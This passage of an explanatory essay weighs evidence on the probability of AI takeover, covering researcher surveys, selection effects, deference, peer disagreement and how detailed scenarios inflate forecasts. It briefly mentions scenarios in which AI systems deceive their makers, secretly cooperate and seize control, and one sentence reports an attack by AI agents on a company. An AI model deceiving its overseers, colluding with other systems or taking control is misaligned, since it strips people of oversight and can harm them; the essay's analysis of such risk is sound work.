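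The median had doubled since 2023, from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less than that suggests. In 2023, 47% of respondents had already given at least 10%, so an increase of three or four percentage points in that share would be enough to double the median. The mean rose by less than two points. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect anything researchers learned from events such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

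*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the same question. Their answers were also around 10%, and more reasoning barely changed them. This adds little support for the figure, because language models learn from what people write, so their estimates probably reflect published opinions, including earlier surveys. The models also gave a typical answer without any private knowledge of AI companies' plans, which suggests that a person could do so just by having read about the subject.

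### People choose their field

The Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and the study of existential risk, surveyed its attendees in February 2026. The public data come from the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. The answers show what a well-informed and influential group thinks, but the group's average could differ from that of AI researchers in general because its members chose to work on such risks, came to a meeting about them or agreed to publication.

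Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, attendees answered a version of AI Impacts' first extinction question. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes this gap partly to who chose to attend. The organisers had also added a reference to "unimpeded" AI development to the question and offered ranges of probabilities to choose from, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys.

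People's choice of work can affect survey averages even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 1,000 students have read the same arguments. A hundred of them put the risk of takeover at 40% and the other 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 5.8%. If 25 of the worried students and nine of the others take jobs in AI safety, the average in that field will be about 30%. If five of the worried students and 180 of the others take jobs building AI, the average there will be about 3%. A survey of either field would misrepresent what the students as a whole concluded from the arguments.

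People also learn from their work, so the safety researchers' higher average could be partly due to better knowledge. AI Impacts found that people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities, which fits both explanations. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they choose a field and again some years later.

For AI researchers in general, the direction of the bias is unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers may expect powerful AI sooner, which would raise their estimate of a takeover by 2070. They may also be more confident that people can control it, which would lower the estimate.

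Individual statements are the most selective evidence. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies and had released 12 of the interviews when Smartmania reported on the series. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts. It acknowledged that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview and that safety teams were overrepresented.

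Public figures' estimates also tend to answer different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave extinction a greater than 10% chance within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave it about 50% without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. These figures can't sensibly be averaged because they cover different periods and conditions. Even careful wording can change when an estimate is repeated. The summary above L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "this decade", which would cut the period from ten years to about four.

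A Delphi study can reduce some of these problems by having experts answer the same questions over several rounds and letting them revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one with 272 experts and three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. But the examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the answers provide little information about takeover. Repeated rounds also don't make the sample of experts more representative.

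### Should policymakers use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on such estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that evidence for an existential risk is bound to be somewhat speculative, because it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence. But governments must also set priorities, and they don't worry much about other speculative risks, such as alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on speculation makes it look more solid than it is.

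Their objection applies to rare, unique or distant events in systems that are not purely physical. Astronomers can use an asteroid's orbit to calculate its chance of hitting the Earth, and insurers can count past house fires. A forecaster of AI takeover has no well-tested theory of how such systems will behave and no past takeovers to count. But the forecaster's 5% looks just like an insurer's, and a policymaker may put both into the same cost-benefit calculation.

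Karger defends forecasting by arguing that policymakers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. A legislator who holds hearings on AI risk assumes that the risk is large enough to matter. If people state their probabilities, others can see where they disagree and ask what one side has missed. He compares collecting these probabilities to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have repeated for decades to track how expectations change. He concedes that researchers don't know how to get reliable forecasts of improbable events, and that the numbers could be too high or too low. He also understands why a policymaker would hesitate to act on a number from strangers who don't explain their reasoning.

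Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. It adds that probabilities can complement scenario planning and qualitative predictions. Such track records help in judging forecasts of AI progress, but less in judging forecasts of takeover, which also depends on what goals AI systems will have and how people will respond. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or would make things worse.

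A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested starting with the decision that the forecast is meant to inform. The exact probability matters only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%. All the averages from AI Impacts' 2023 survey are above that, so the wording of the question doesn't affect the decision. The choice of whom to survey does affect it, because the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. If the safeguard is worthwhile only above 8%, the decision depends on which question AI Impacts asked and whether the policymaker uses the median or the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is convincing if the threshold is 8%, but much less so if it is 1%.

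### What a survey can support

Surveys are most reliable as evidence about what researchers believe. In 2023, a majority of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or a comparable outcome, although 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones. This contradicts the assumption, which AI Impacts described as common, that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. Even if the probabilities are worthless as forecasts, the answers show that concern is common in the field and often coexists with optimism.

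A forecaster can also use the spread of answers to check whether their own view is unusual. Someone who puts the risk of takeover at 90%, or at one in a million, can see that few AI researchers agree. They then have a reason to find out what the others think and look for a mistake. The disagreement alone doesn't justify moving to the average, since many respondents have thought about the subject less than the forecaster has.

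Because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged, its surveys also show how opinion changes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while their median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. Respondents also predicted when AI would manage 39 specific tasks, such as building a payment-processing website from scratch. Researchers can score those predictions as the dates pass, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does for a different survey.

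## If you understand the arguments, do other people's opinions still count?

A forecaster who has read Carlsmith's report and its main critics may learn that the median AI researcher gives extinction or a similar disaster a 5% or 10% chance. Many of those researchers have presumably come across the same arguments, so treating their answers as further evidence could mean counting the arguments twice. But the forecaster may have misjudged the arguments, and other people's answers could reveal the mistake.

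### When an argument makes an opinion redundant

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky claimed that argument screens off authority. One piece of evidence screens off another if the second no longer changes the probability once we know the first. He illustrates this with a sidewalk beside a sprinkler. The sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, and while it runs there is a 90% chance that the sidewalk is slippery. If we know only that it is night, we should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is running, we should put it at 90% whether or not we also know that it is night, because the time of day affects the sidewalk only through the sprinkler.

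Yudkowsky described arguments and experts as the same kind of chain:

truth → arguments → expert opinion

If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who see those arguments tend to accept the claim. An expert's belief is therefore evidence that good arguments exist, which is evidence that the claim is true. But someone who already understands the arguments learns nothing more about the claim from the expert's belief. In symbols, P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

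He gave the example of a man called Arthur who hears one surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a 14-year-old delinquent. At first Arthur believes the geologist far more readily. If both then make equally good technical cases, with references that check out, the geologist keeps at best a small advantage. Credentials don't make arguments redundant in the same way. If one person explains a claim about physics well and another explains a different claim badly, Arthur should still favor the well-explained claim after learning that the two have equal credentials.

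This works only if the reader understands the argument well enough to tell whether it succeeds, and the argument includes everything that convinced the expert, such as unpublished experiments or the advice of other experts. Yudkowsky accepted that people never fully meet these conditions. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and some steps in an argument take decades of experience to judge. He would trust a statement about probability theory slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if it came from himself. But he thought a strong argument could easily outweigh this advantage, and he had found a small error in one of Jaynes's books by checking the algebra.

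Commenters thought the gap between theory and practice was wider. One said that people's stated arguments are often only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another pointed out that an expert will judge the facts of a murder case better than other people who know the same facts. A third suggested global warming as an exception, because so many observations bear on it that people will do worse by trying to check the evidence themselves than by trying to choose a reliable authority.

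The case that AI might take over meets some of the conditions. Carlsmith published his premises and his reasons for them, so a patient reader can follow most of the argument. But someone who has never trained an AI system may struggle to judge how likely training is to produce unintended goals.

### Counting the same argument twice

A numerical example shows how much opinions can add. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, before she encounters a new argument for it. The argument has a 60% chance of holding up under perfect scrutiny if takeover is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, so an argument that holds up has a Bayes factor of 3. If she judges arguments perfectly and finds that this one holds up, her odds become 3 to 9, and her credence rises to 25%.

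She then hears that many experts find the argument convincing. If they have no other evidence, she should stay at 25%. Treating their agreement as a second factor of 3 would count the argument twice and move her odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. If the experts also have private evidence with a Bayes factor of 1.5, her odds should be 4.5 to 9, or 33%.

Forecasters can misjudge arguments. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% credence in AI takeover and is right 80% of the time about whether an argument holds up. Suppose also that a particular argument has a 60% chance of holding up if takeover is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. She will find the argument convincing with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 if takeover is coming, and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if it isn't. Her finding it convincing has a Bayes factor of only 0.56/0.32 = 1.75, so her credence should rise from 10% to 16%.

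A second reader can now help. If he is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are independent, the probability that both find the argument convincing is 0.40 if takeover is coming and 0.16 if it isn't.

| What the forecaster learns | Bayes factor | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect judge finds that the argument holds up | 3 | 25% |
| The same, with experts who only repeat the argument wrongly counted as new evidence | 9 | 50% |
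| The same, with experts who have private evidence worth a factor of 1.5 | 4.5 | 33% |
| One reader who is right 80% of the time finds it convincing | 1.75 | 16% |
| Two such readers find it convincing | 2.5 | 22% |
| Three such readers find it convincing | 2.85 | 24% |

Further readers can only make the forecaster more certain that the argument holds up, and even complete certainty would multiply her odds by only 3. If she multiplied her odds by 1.75 for each of ten readers, she would reach 97%, while the correct answer is just under 25%.

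Other people's opinions can therefore supply private evidence and check a forecaster's reading of an argument. Opinions that share a source add nothing else. The check is weaker if readers make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned the subject from the same teacher or because a vivid story makes a poor argument seem strong to all of them. If the second reader always made the same mistakes as the forecaster, his agreement would leave the factor at 1.75.

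The AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey mostly provide a limited check on a forecaster's own reasoning, since few of them had studied the subject. Employees of AI companies are more likely to have private evidence, such as unpublished test results or knowledge of how managers respond to warnings. Forecasters could better decide how much weight to give each answer if surveys asked respondents whether they know something relevant that isn't public, and how much it changed their estimate.

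### When other people judge the argument better

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that he had assumed the asymmetry between argument and authority. The commenter thought that rearranging Yudkowsky's words would make an equally plausible case that authority screens off evidence.

This is nearly true for a reader who judges arguments much less well than the experts do. Suppose the forecaster is still right 80% of the time, but an independent expert is right 99% of the time. If she knows only that the expert finds the argument convincing, her credence should be 24.4%. Her own verdict then hardly matters, since her credence should rise to 24.8% if she agrees with the expert and fall to 22.8% if she doesn't. Yudkowsky's conclusion does hold for someone who can judge the argument about as well as the experts, and he had stated that the reader must be able to understand it.

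For someone whose judgement is no better than a coin flip, every argument has a Bayes factor of 1. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) described being in roughly this position. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and thought it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him again. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, whose theories seemed equally well supported but contradicted each other. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

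He noted that this is the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and the reader should keep their prior. A reader who can only slightly tell good arguments from bad is in nearly the same position. If they accept every argument that holds up, but also 80% of those that don't, being convinced gives them a factor of only about 1.1. In the worked example, they should move from 10% to 11%.

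Alexander still trusted his own reasoning on most subjects, and he was glad that some people never learn to distrust theirs. Such people are more likely to adopt dangerous or foolish beliefs, but he thought only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

A commenter replied that judging strange claims is easier than Alexander suggested, and gave AI as an example. The commenter had been confused about the subject, then read papers and textbooks, talked to friends who did AI research, and formed a picture that seemed accurate enough. Even a non-specialist can notice that a claim depends on five separate hypotheses, or that a study had 15 subjects. But feeling able to judge a subject is only weak evidence that one can, because another commenter knew people with science PhDs who sounded just as confident and believed that global warming was a hoax.

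Alexander's solution is harder to apply to AI takeover. He could rely on archaeologists because they had spent their careers on the evidence and had a mainstream view for him to adopt. Most AI researchers work on something other than takeover, and they disagree widely about it, so a forecaster who distrusts her own judgement has no comparable consensus to adopt. She can still test herself as Alexander did, by reading the best case for a 1% risk and the best case for a 90% risk. If each seems obviously correct while she is reading it, she should change her forecast very little in response to either.

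### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have examined what people should do when an "epistemic peer", someone equally capable who has considered the same evidence, disagrees with them. In Kelly (2010), the peers have no particular reason to think either is better at assessing the relevant considerations, and their track records suggest they are about equally reliable.

In the worked example, suppose that one reader finds the argument convincing and the other doesn't. Since each is right 80% of the time, this split is equally probable whether or not the argument holds up. The Bayes factor is 1, so both readers should return to 10%. On their own, the convinced reader would have been at 16% and the unconvinced one at 7%, which average 11.5%. Giving both readers equal weight can therefore mean different things, and Jehle and Fitelson (2009) consider several precise versions of the equal-weight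 rule.

The best-known version is Adam Elga's Equal Weight View, which Weatherson quotes and criticises in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (2009). When an adviser disagrees with you, Elga thinks you should ask what chance you would have given yourself of being right in such a disagreement before you considered the question. If you regarded the adviser as your equal, the answer is 50%. On this view, you can't then downgrade the adviser just because you think they got this question wrong.

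David Christensen supports a similar view with a restaurant example. Two friends always split the bill, add a 20% tip and do the arithmetic in their heads. When they have disagreed in the past, each has been right equally often. Tonight one gets $42 and the other $45. Christensen thinks the friend who got $42 should become about equally confident in the two answers. Weatherson points out that if the bill was $70, half of it is $35, and the tip adds $7. The friend who got $42 has all this information, and $42 follows from it with certainty.

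According to Weatherson, the Equal Weight View depends on the premise that judgements screen off evidence, the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. If detectives already know that a suspect was at the scene of a crime, finding her fingerprints there adds nothing to the case against her. Similarly, if judgements screen off the evidence behind them, the two friends are left with two conflicting judgements of equal reliability, which cancel out. But if the evidence still counts, it can support one judgement over the other.

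Weatherson rejects the premise that a judgement replaces the evidence behind it, because a further judgement about what to make of the first should then replace that one too, and so on without end. He imagines a baseball fan who knows he is slightly overconfident, so that when he says 75%, the right figure is 73%. If he must treat 73% as a new judgement and correct it in the same way, he gets 71%, and further corrections take him down to 50%. Only 0%, 50% and 100% stay the same when corrected, even if the fan knows that the home team is much stronger but not certain to win.

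In practice, a forecaster whose record shows she is overconfident can correct her forecasts just once. That record consists of her uncorrected forecasts, so it gives her no reason to adjust the corrected ones again. This doesn't justify the general claim that judgements replace evidence, but it does let people learn from their track records.

Christensen also describes a medical resident who prescribes a treatment and then learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. Christensen thinks the resident should become less confident in the treatment. Weatherson replies that if facts about one's own reliability can lower confidence, they should sometimes raise it. In his example, a doctor called Helen has worked for 12 hours, when doctors tend to be too cautious. A drug will probably help her patient, but she hasn't yet done the tests that would rule out serious harm. If she corrected for her supposed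 caution, she would skip the tests, which Weatherson considers terrible medical practice.

Helen's case is a weaker objection to Christensen than it seems. She could become slightly more confident in the drug and still order the tests, because a wrong prescription could do far more harm than a short delay. Similarly, a forecaster can adjust her credence in response to other people's doubts without letting those doubts determine which precautions she supports.

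Kelly defends an intermediate position, the total evidence view, in which both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count. If two peers disagree, the one who assessed the evidence correctly may have good reason to revise their opinion less than the other. This is hard for a forecaster to apply, because each peer will usually think their own assessment is the correct one.

In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) proposes combining people's reasons instead of their conclusions, and then believing whatever those reasons support. The two friends in the restaurant can do this by looking at the bill together. Comparing their forecasts of takeover would take longer, but they could go through Carlsmith's premises and find the first one they disagree on. In the worked example, if a discussion raised the forecaster's accuracy in judging the argument from 80% to 95%, her finding it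 convincing would have a Bayes factor of about 2.6. That is slightly more than she would gain from learning only that a second reader agreed with her.

Pooling reasons doesn't help when people lack the time or skill to assess them. A reviewer of *Normative Externalism* thought there was probably something good about following standards that are rational for a person to accept, even if they turn out to be wrong. An exhausted doctor with no time to recheck a prescription has good reason to ask a colleague. Similarly, a forecaster with only an hour to spend on AI may do better to start from other people's estimates.

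### Should you trust yourself more than the average?

Epistemic modesty applies the idea of equal weight to everyone who is well placed to judge a question. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, defended a strong form of it in 2017. He thinks a person's credence should follow the consensus of such people, with her own opinion counting as just one among many. In his view, she can also keep a separate estimate based on her own reading of the arguments for use in research and discussion, but she shouldn't act on that estimate alone.

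Yudkowsky criticised modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He thinks people should consider whether the experts in a field have both the ability and the incentive to reach the right answer. For example, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, partly because the bank's decision-makers had little to gain personally from correcting it. This approach allows someone to defer to experts in one field and confidently disagree with those in another.

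By this standard, AI researchers' estimates of takeover deserve less deference than their estimates of how a training method will perform. Their careers depend partly on being right about training methods, and experiments quickly show when they are wrong. They aren't rewarded for accurate estimates of takeover and get no feedback on them. But the forecaster gets no feedback on her own estimate either, so this is no reason to think her judgement is better.

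Disagreement about modesty itself is also a problem for modesty. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, notes that some epistemic peers of those who hold the Equal Weight View reject it. By the view's own standard, people who believe it should then become less confident in it. This is a serious problem for a principle meant to govern all beliefs, but it matters less to a forecaster who averages opinions only because she expects the average to be more accurate than her own estimate. She can treat averaging as a fallible method and stop using it where it works badly.

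### How much weight should Yudkowsky's opinion get?

Yudkowsky's opinion of AI risk is a useful test case because it is well known and extreme. By 2022 he was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel thought that people new to the subject could reasonably defer to those who had studied it for years. But he didn't think they should give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time. He noted that Yudkowsky hadn't asked people to defer to him and had set out his arguments at length.

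Garfinkel based this on several past predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he described a small group in a basement that finds a few deep insights and builds an AI that can improve its own code. AI progress has since depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel acknowledged that he had deliberately chosen bad predictions and that a complete review would make Yudkowsky look better.

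A track record like this can help a forecaster estimate how reliable someone's judgement is. In the worked example, if a reader who is right 80% of the time finds the argument convincing, the Bayes factor is 1.75. If the reader's record suggests an accuracy of only 60%, the factor falls to about 1.2. But the forecaster should adjust only the weight she gives the reader's opinion. If she can check the argument herself, its author's earlier mistakes don't make it weaker.

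One commenter objected that Garfinkel was measuring the wrong quality, because people with original ideas about a new subject will make some bad predictions, while people who never make bold claims can keep a clean record. The commenter thought readers should use Yudkowsky's views mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously, and could correct for his overconfidence. Garfinkel replied that being innovative and giving accurate probabilities are different skills. His readers already took AI risk seriously, but still needed to know whether the probability of everyone dying soon was closer to 5% or 99%.

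Garfinkel's distinction is more useful to a forecaster. Yudkowsky's originality is a good reason to read his arguments, but it doesn't show that his probabilities are accurate. The exact probability can also affect decisions. Another commenter gave the example of work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity. That work matters in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone anyway, but in half of all cases if the probability is 50%.

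Garfinkel suggested that people who want to defer could give a lot of weight to the average view of smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He considered this better than relying on Yudkowsky but still far from ideal, because some of these people deserve more weight than others, and people who choose to study AI risk may tend to overestimate it. He himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent.

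He also worried about deference cascades, in which people defer to others who are themselves deferring. Suppose nine people put the risk of takeover at 2% from their own reading and a famous tenth person puts it at 60%. Their average is 7.8%. If each of the nine moves halfway towards the famous person's figure, the average rises to 33.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI. A later forecaster who defers to that average would mostly be deferring to one person. Surveys could reduce this problem by asking respondents for both the estimate they reach from the arguments alone and the one they hold after considering what other people think.

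## Do detailed scenarios make an outcome seem more likely than it is?

Forecasters who assess the case for takeover themselves, instead of deferring to others, often encounter it as a story. Published scenarios such as *AI 2027* describe in order who builds what, how the systems deceive their makers and when people lose control. Such details make a story easier to believe, but each one makes the whole story less likely to come true.

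The claim that a company automates its AI research, its systems secretly cooperate, and they take over by 2070 can't be more probable than the claim that AI systems take over by 2070, because the first can't be true unless the second is. Each added detail multiplies the probability by the chance that the detail is right given the earlier ones. If a story has twelve details, and each of those chances is 70%, the whole story has a 1.4% chance of being right.

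The probability of takeover is the total for all the ways it could happen, so this arithmetic is not an argument against takeover itself. Showing that one story is far-fetched is a reason to doubt that story and perhaps others like it. The worry about scenarios is that a believable story will lead readers to overestimate the probability of takeover.

### Linda, the physicians and the forecasters

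Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule. They described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the longer description. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman thought people were judging how well each description resembled Linda, and adding "feminist" improves the resemblance.

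Knowing the subject didn't prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of physicians, 103 in all, to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. In one case, a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, a very unusual symptom, both alone and combined with shortness of breath, a typical one. On average, 91% of the physicians ranked such a combination above the unusual symptom alone. Training in statistics helped when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error about Linda.

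The experiments most similar to takeover forecasts used scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students, and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. Most of the congress group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of the estimates.

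| Outcome | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

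The forecasters rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as their colleagues rated a break from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. That probability is higher than the probability of both happening, so it raises their estimate. Tversky and Kahneman thought the bias was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption makes people think of high prices anyway.

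The forecasters' answers can be read more charitably, since nobody saw both versions and so no forecaster contradicted himself. Those who saw only the diplomatic break may not have thought of Poland, in which case their 0.14% was too low and the scenario gave the other group useful information. We can't tell from the experiment which group was closer to the right probability. Under either reading, the professionals' estimates for a simple outcome depended heavily on whether the question mentioned a cause.

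The Linda experiment avoids this problem because the same people compared both descriptions. But people who read the two together might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, in which case ranking the longer description higher wouldn't be a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by having people rate each description on a scale of likelihood, and 82% still rated the longer one higher.

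Asking about numbers of people instead of percentages makes the error much less common. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the narrower group. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The share fell to 11% when students also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Jason Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies.

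A reader of AI scenarios can use this technique by first writing down how many of 100 possible futures contain a takeover of any kind, then asking how many of those futures resemble the scenario. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, a 2007 essay on these experiments, Yudkowsky invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studied superforecasters, used a version of the flood example in a 2015 Edge discussion and called awareness of such errors an important part of forecaster training.

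### Dividing an event into cases

A list of possible routes to takeover can affect a forecast even if none of the routes has much detail. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. In their theory, the judged probability of a hypothesis H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

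s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

Here s is the support for each description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. Dividing H into specific cases, which psychologists call unpacking, can increase its support by reminding people of cases they had forgotten or making familiar ones more prominent. Suppose a forecaster's support is 1 for takeover and 9 for no takeover, so she gives takeover a 10% chance. After she reads about three routes to takeover, its support rises to 2 and her estimate rises to 18%. If she then reads about ways humanity could avoid takeover, and support for no takeover also doubles, to 18, her estimate returns to 10%.

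Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found that doctors judged the same set of possibilities more likely when more of them were named. They told 59 physicians at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list had three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. The second group gave an average total of 69% to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list.

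In a second experiment, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, such as dying in hospital or living more than ten years. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

Unpacking may well have improved the physicians' judgement in the Stanford case. Appendicitis is an obvious possible cause of pain in that part of the abdomen, and physicians who saw the short list seem to have given too little weight to what it left out. In Tel Aviv, however, all four groups gave their outcome a higher probability than its frequency in the medical literature. Naming a possibility can therefore correct an estimate that was too low or make it too high, and a forecaster can't tell which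 has happened from the rise alone. Redelmeier and colleagues recommended unpacking the alternatives to a favoured hypothesis to reduce overconfidence.

This could help explain why respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave disaster a higher mean probability when the question mentioned only that outcome than when it also described the alternatives.

Naming specific cases of an event doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) asked 162 students questions such as how likely it was that a cheerful eight-year-old hated some types of pets. Some students were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others about "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the questions, the average estimate was 56.2% with no example, 57.3% with a typical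 example like tarantulas, and 44.6% with an unlikely one like horses. Adding an example can't have made the event less probable, because every question still covered all the other types.

Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, report six studies in which extra detail often made an event seem less likely, especially when the details were easy to bring to mind. They suggest that more complicated descriptions take more effort to read, and that people treat this effort as a sign that the event is improbable. So a scenario that includes an exotic weapon could make readers too sceptical of takeover, even if the weapon is only one of many possible means. The experiments are stronger evidence that descriptions distort estimates than that detail always inflates them.

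### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Businesses pay consultants to help them imagine different futures, partly to counter overconfidence. The consultants ask clients to "construct full-fledged stories" about what might push the world towards each future, according to a passage from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) quoted by Econlib (2006). Tetlock tested whether this kind of exercise improved political experts' forecasts.

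The participants were some of the experts whose predictions Tetlock had been scoring for the book, a project that ran for almost 20 years. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. He divided them by style of thinking. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to everything, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ideas, see the case for opposing outcomes and change their minds more readily. On ordinary questions, the foxes' forecasts were more accurate.

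Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes an exercise about whether Canada would break up, held around the time of a Quebec independence referendum. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100%. They then considered many scenarios that combined election results for the separatist party, the result of a referendum, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Their probabilities for these scenarios added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among the foxes.

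The experts then had to adjust their numbers to total 100%, but this didn't bring the foxes back to their original estimates, because the outcome that gains the most from being imagined in detail keeps part of that gain. Suppose a forecaster first gives a country's break-up 20% and its continued unity 80%. After imagining many ways the country could split, he gives those scenarios 60% in total and the scenarios for unity 100%. Scaling both figures down to total 100% leaves break-up at 37.5%, almost twice his first estimate.

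The exercise reduced the foxes' accuracy to the level of the hedgehogs, who were much less affected. The habits that made foxes good forecasters may have harmed them here, because people who readily imagine different outcomes will find more of the scenarios believable. But Canada stayed together, so any method that made people take change more seriously would have reduced their accuracy. The same exercise might have helped where a dramatic change did occur. The results give more reason to distrust the size of the increase than to assume the first estimate was right.

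Tetlock still used scenarios in his later Good Judgment Project, which trained some forecasters in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development. According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the scenario training taught people to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and make sure the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%.

### What scenarios are useful for

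Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes scenario planning and forecasting as methods with opposite weaknesses. The strategist Herman Kahn valued scenarios about nuclear war because nobody had experienced one, and a detailed story could substitute for that experience. Forecasting divides the future into separate events and gives each a probability, which works best when people already know which events to ask about. Tversky and Kahneman also thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but they objected to using a scenario as the main way to estimate a probability.

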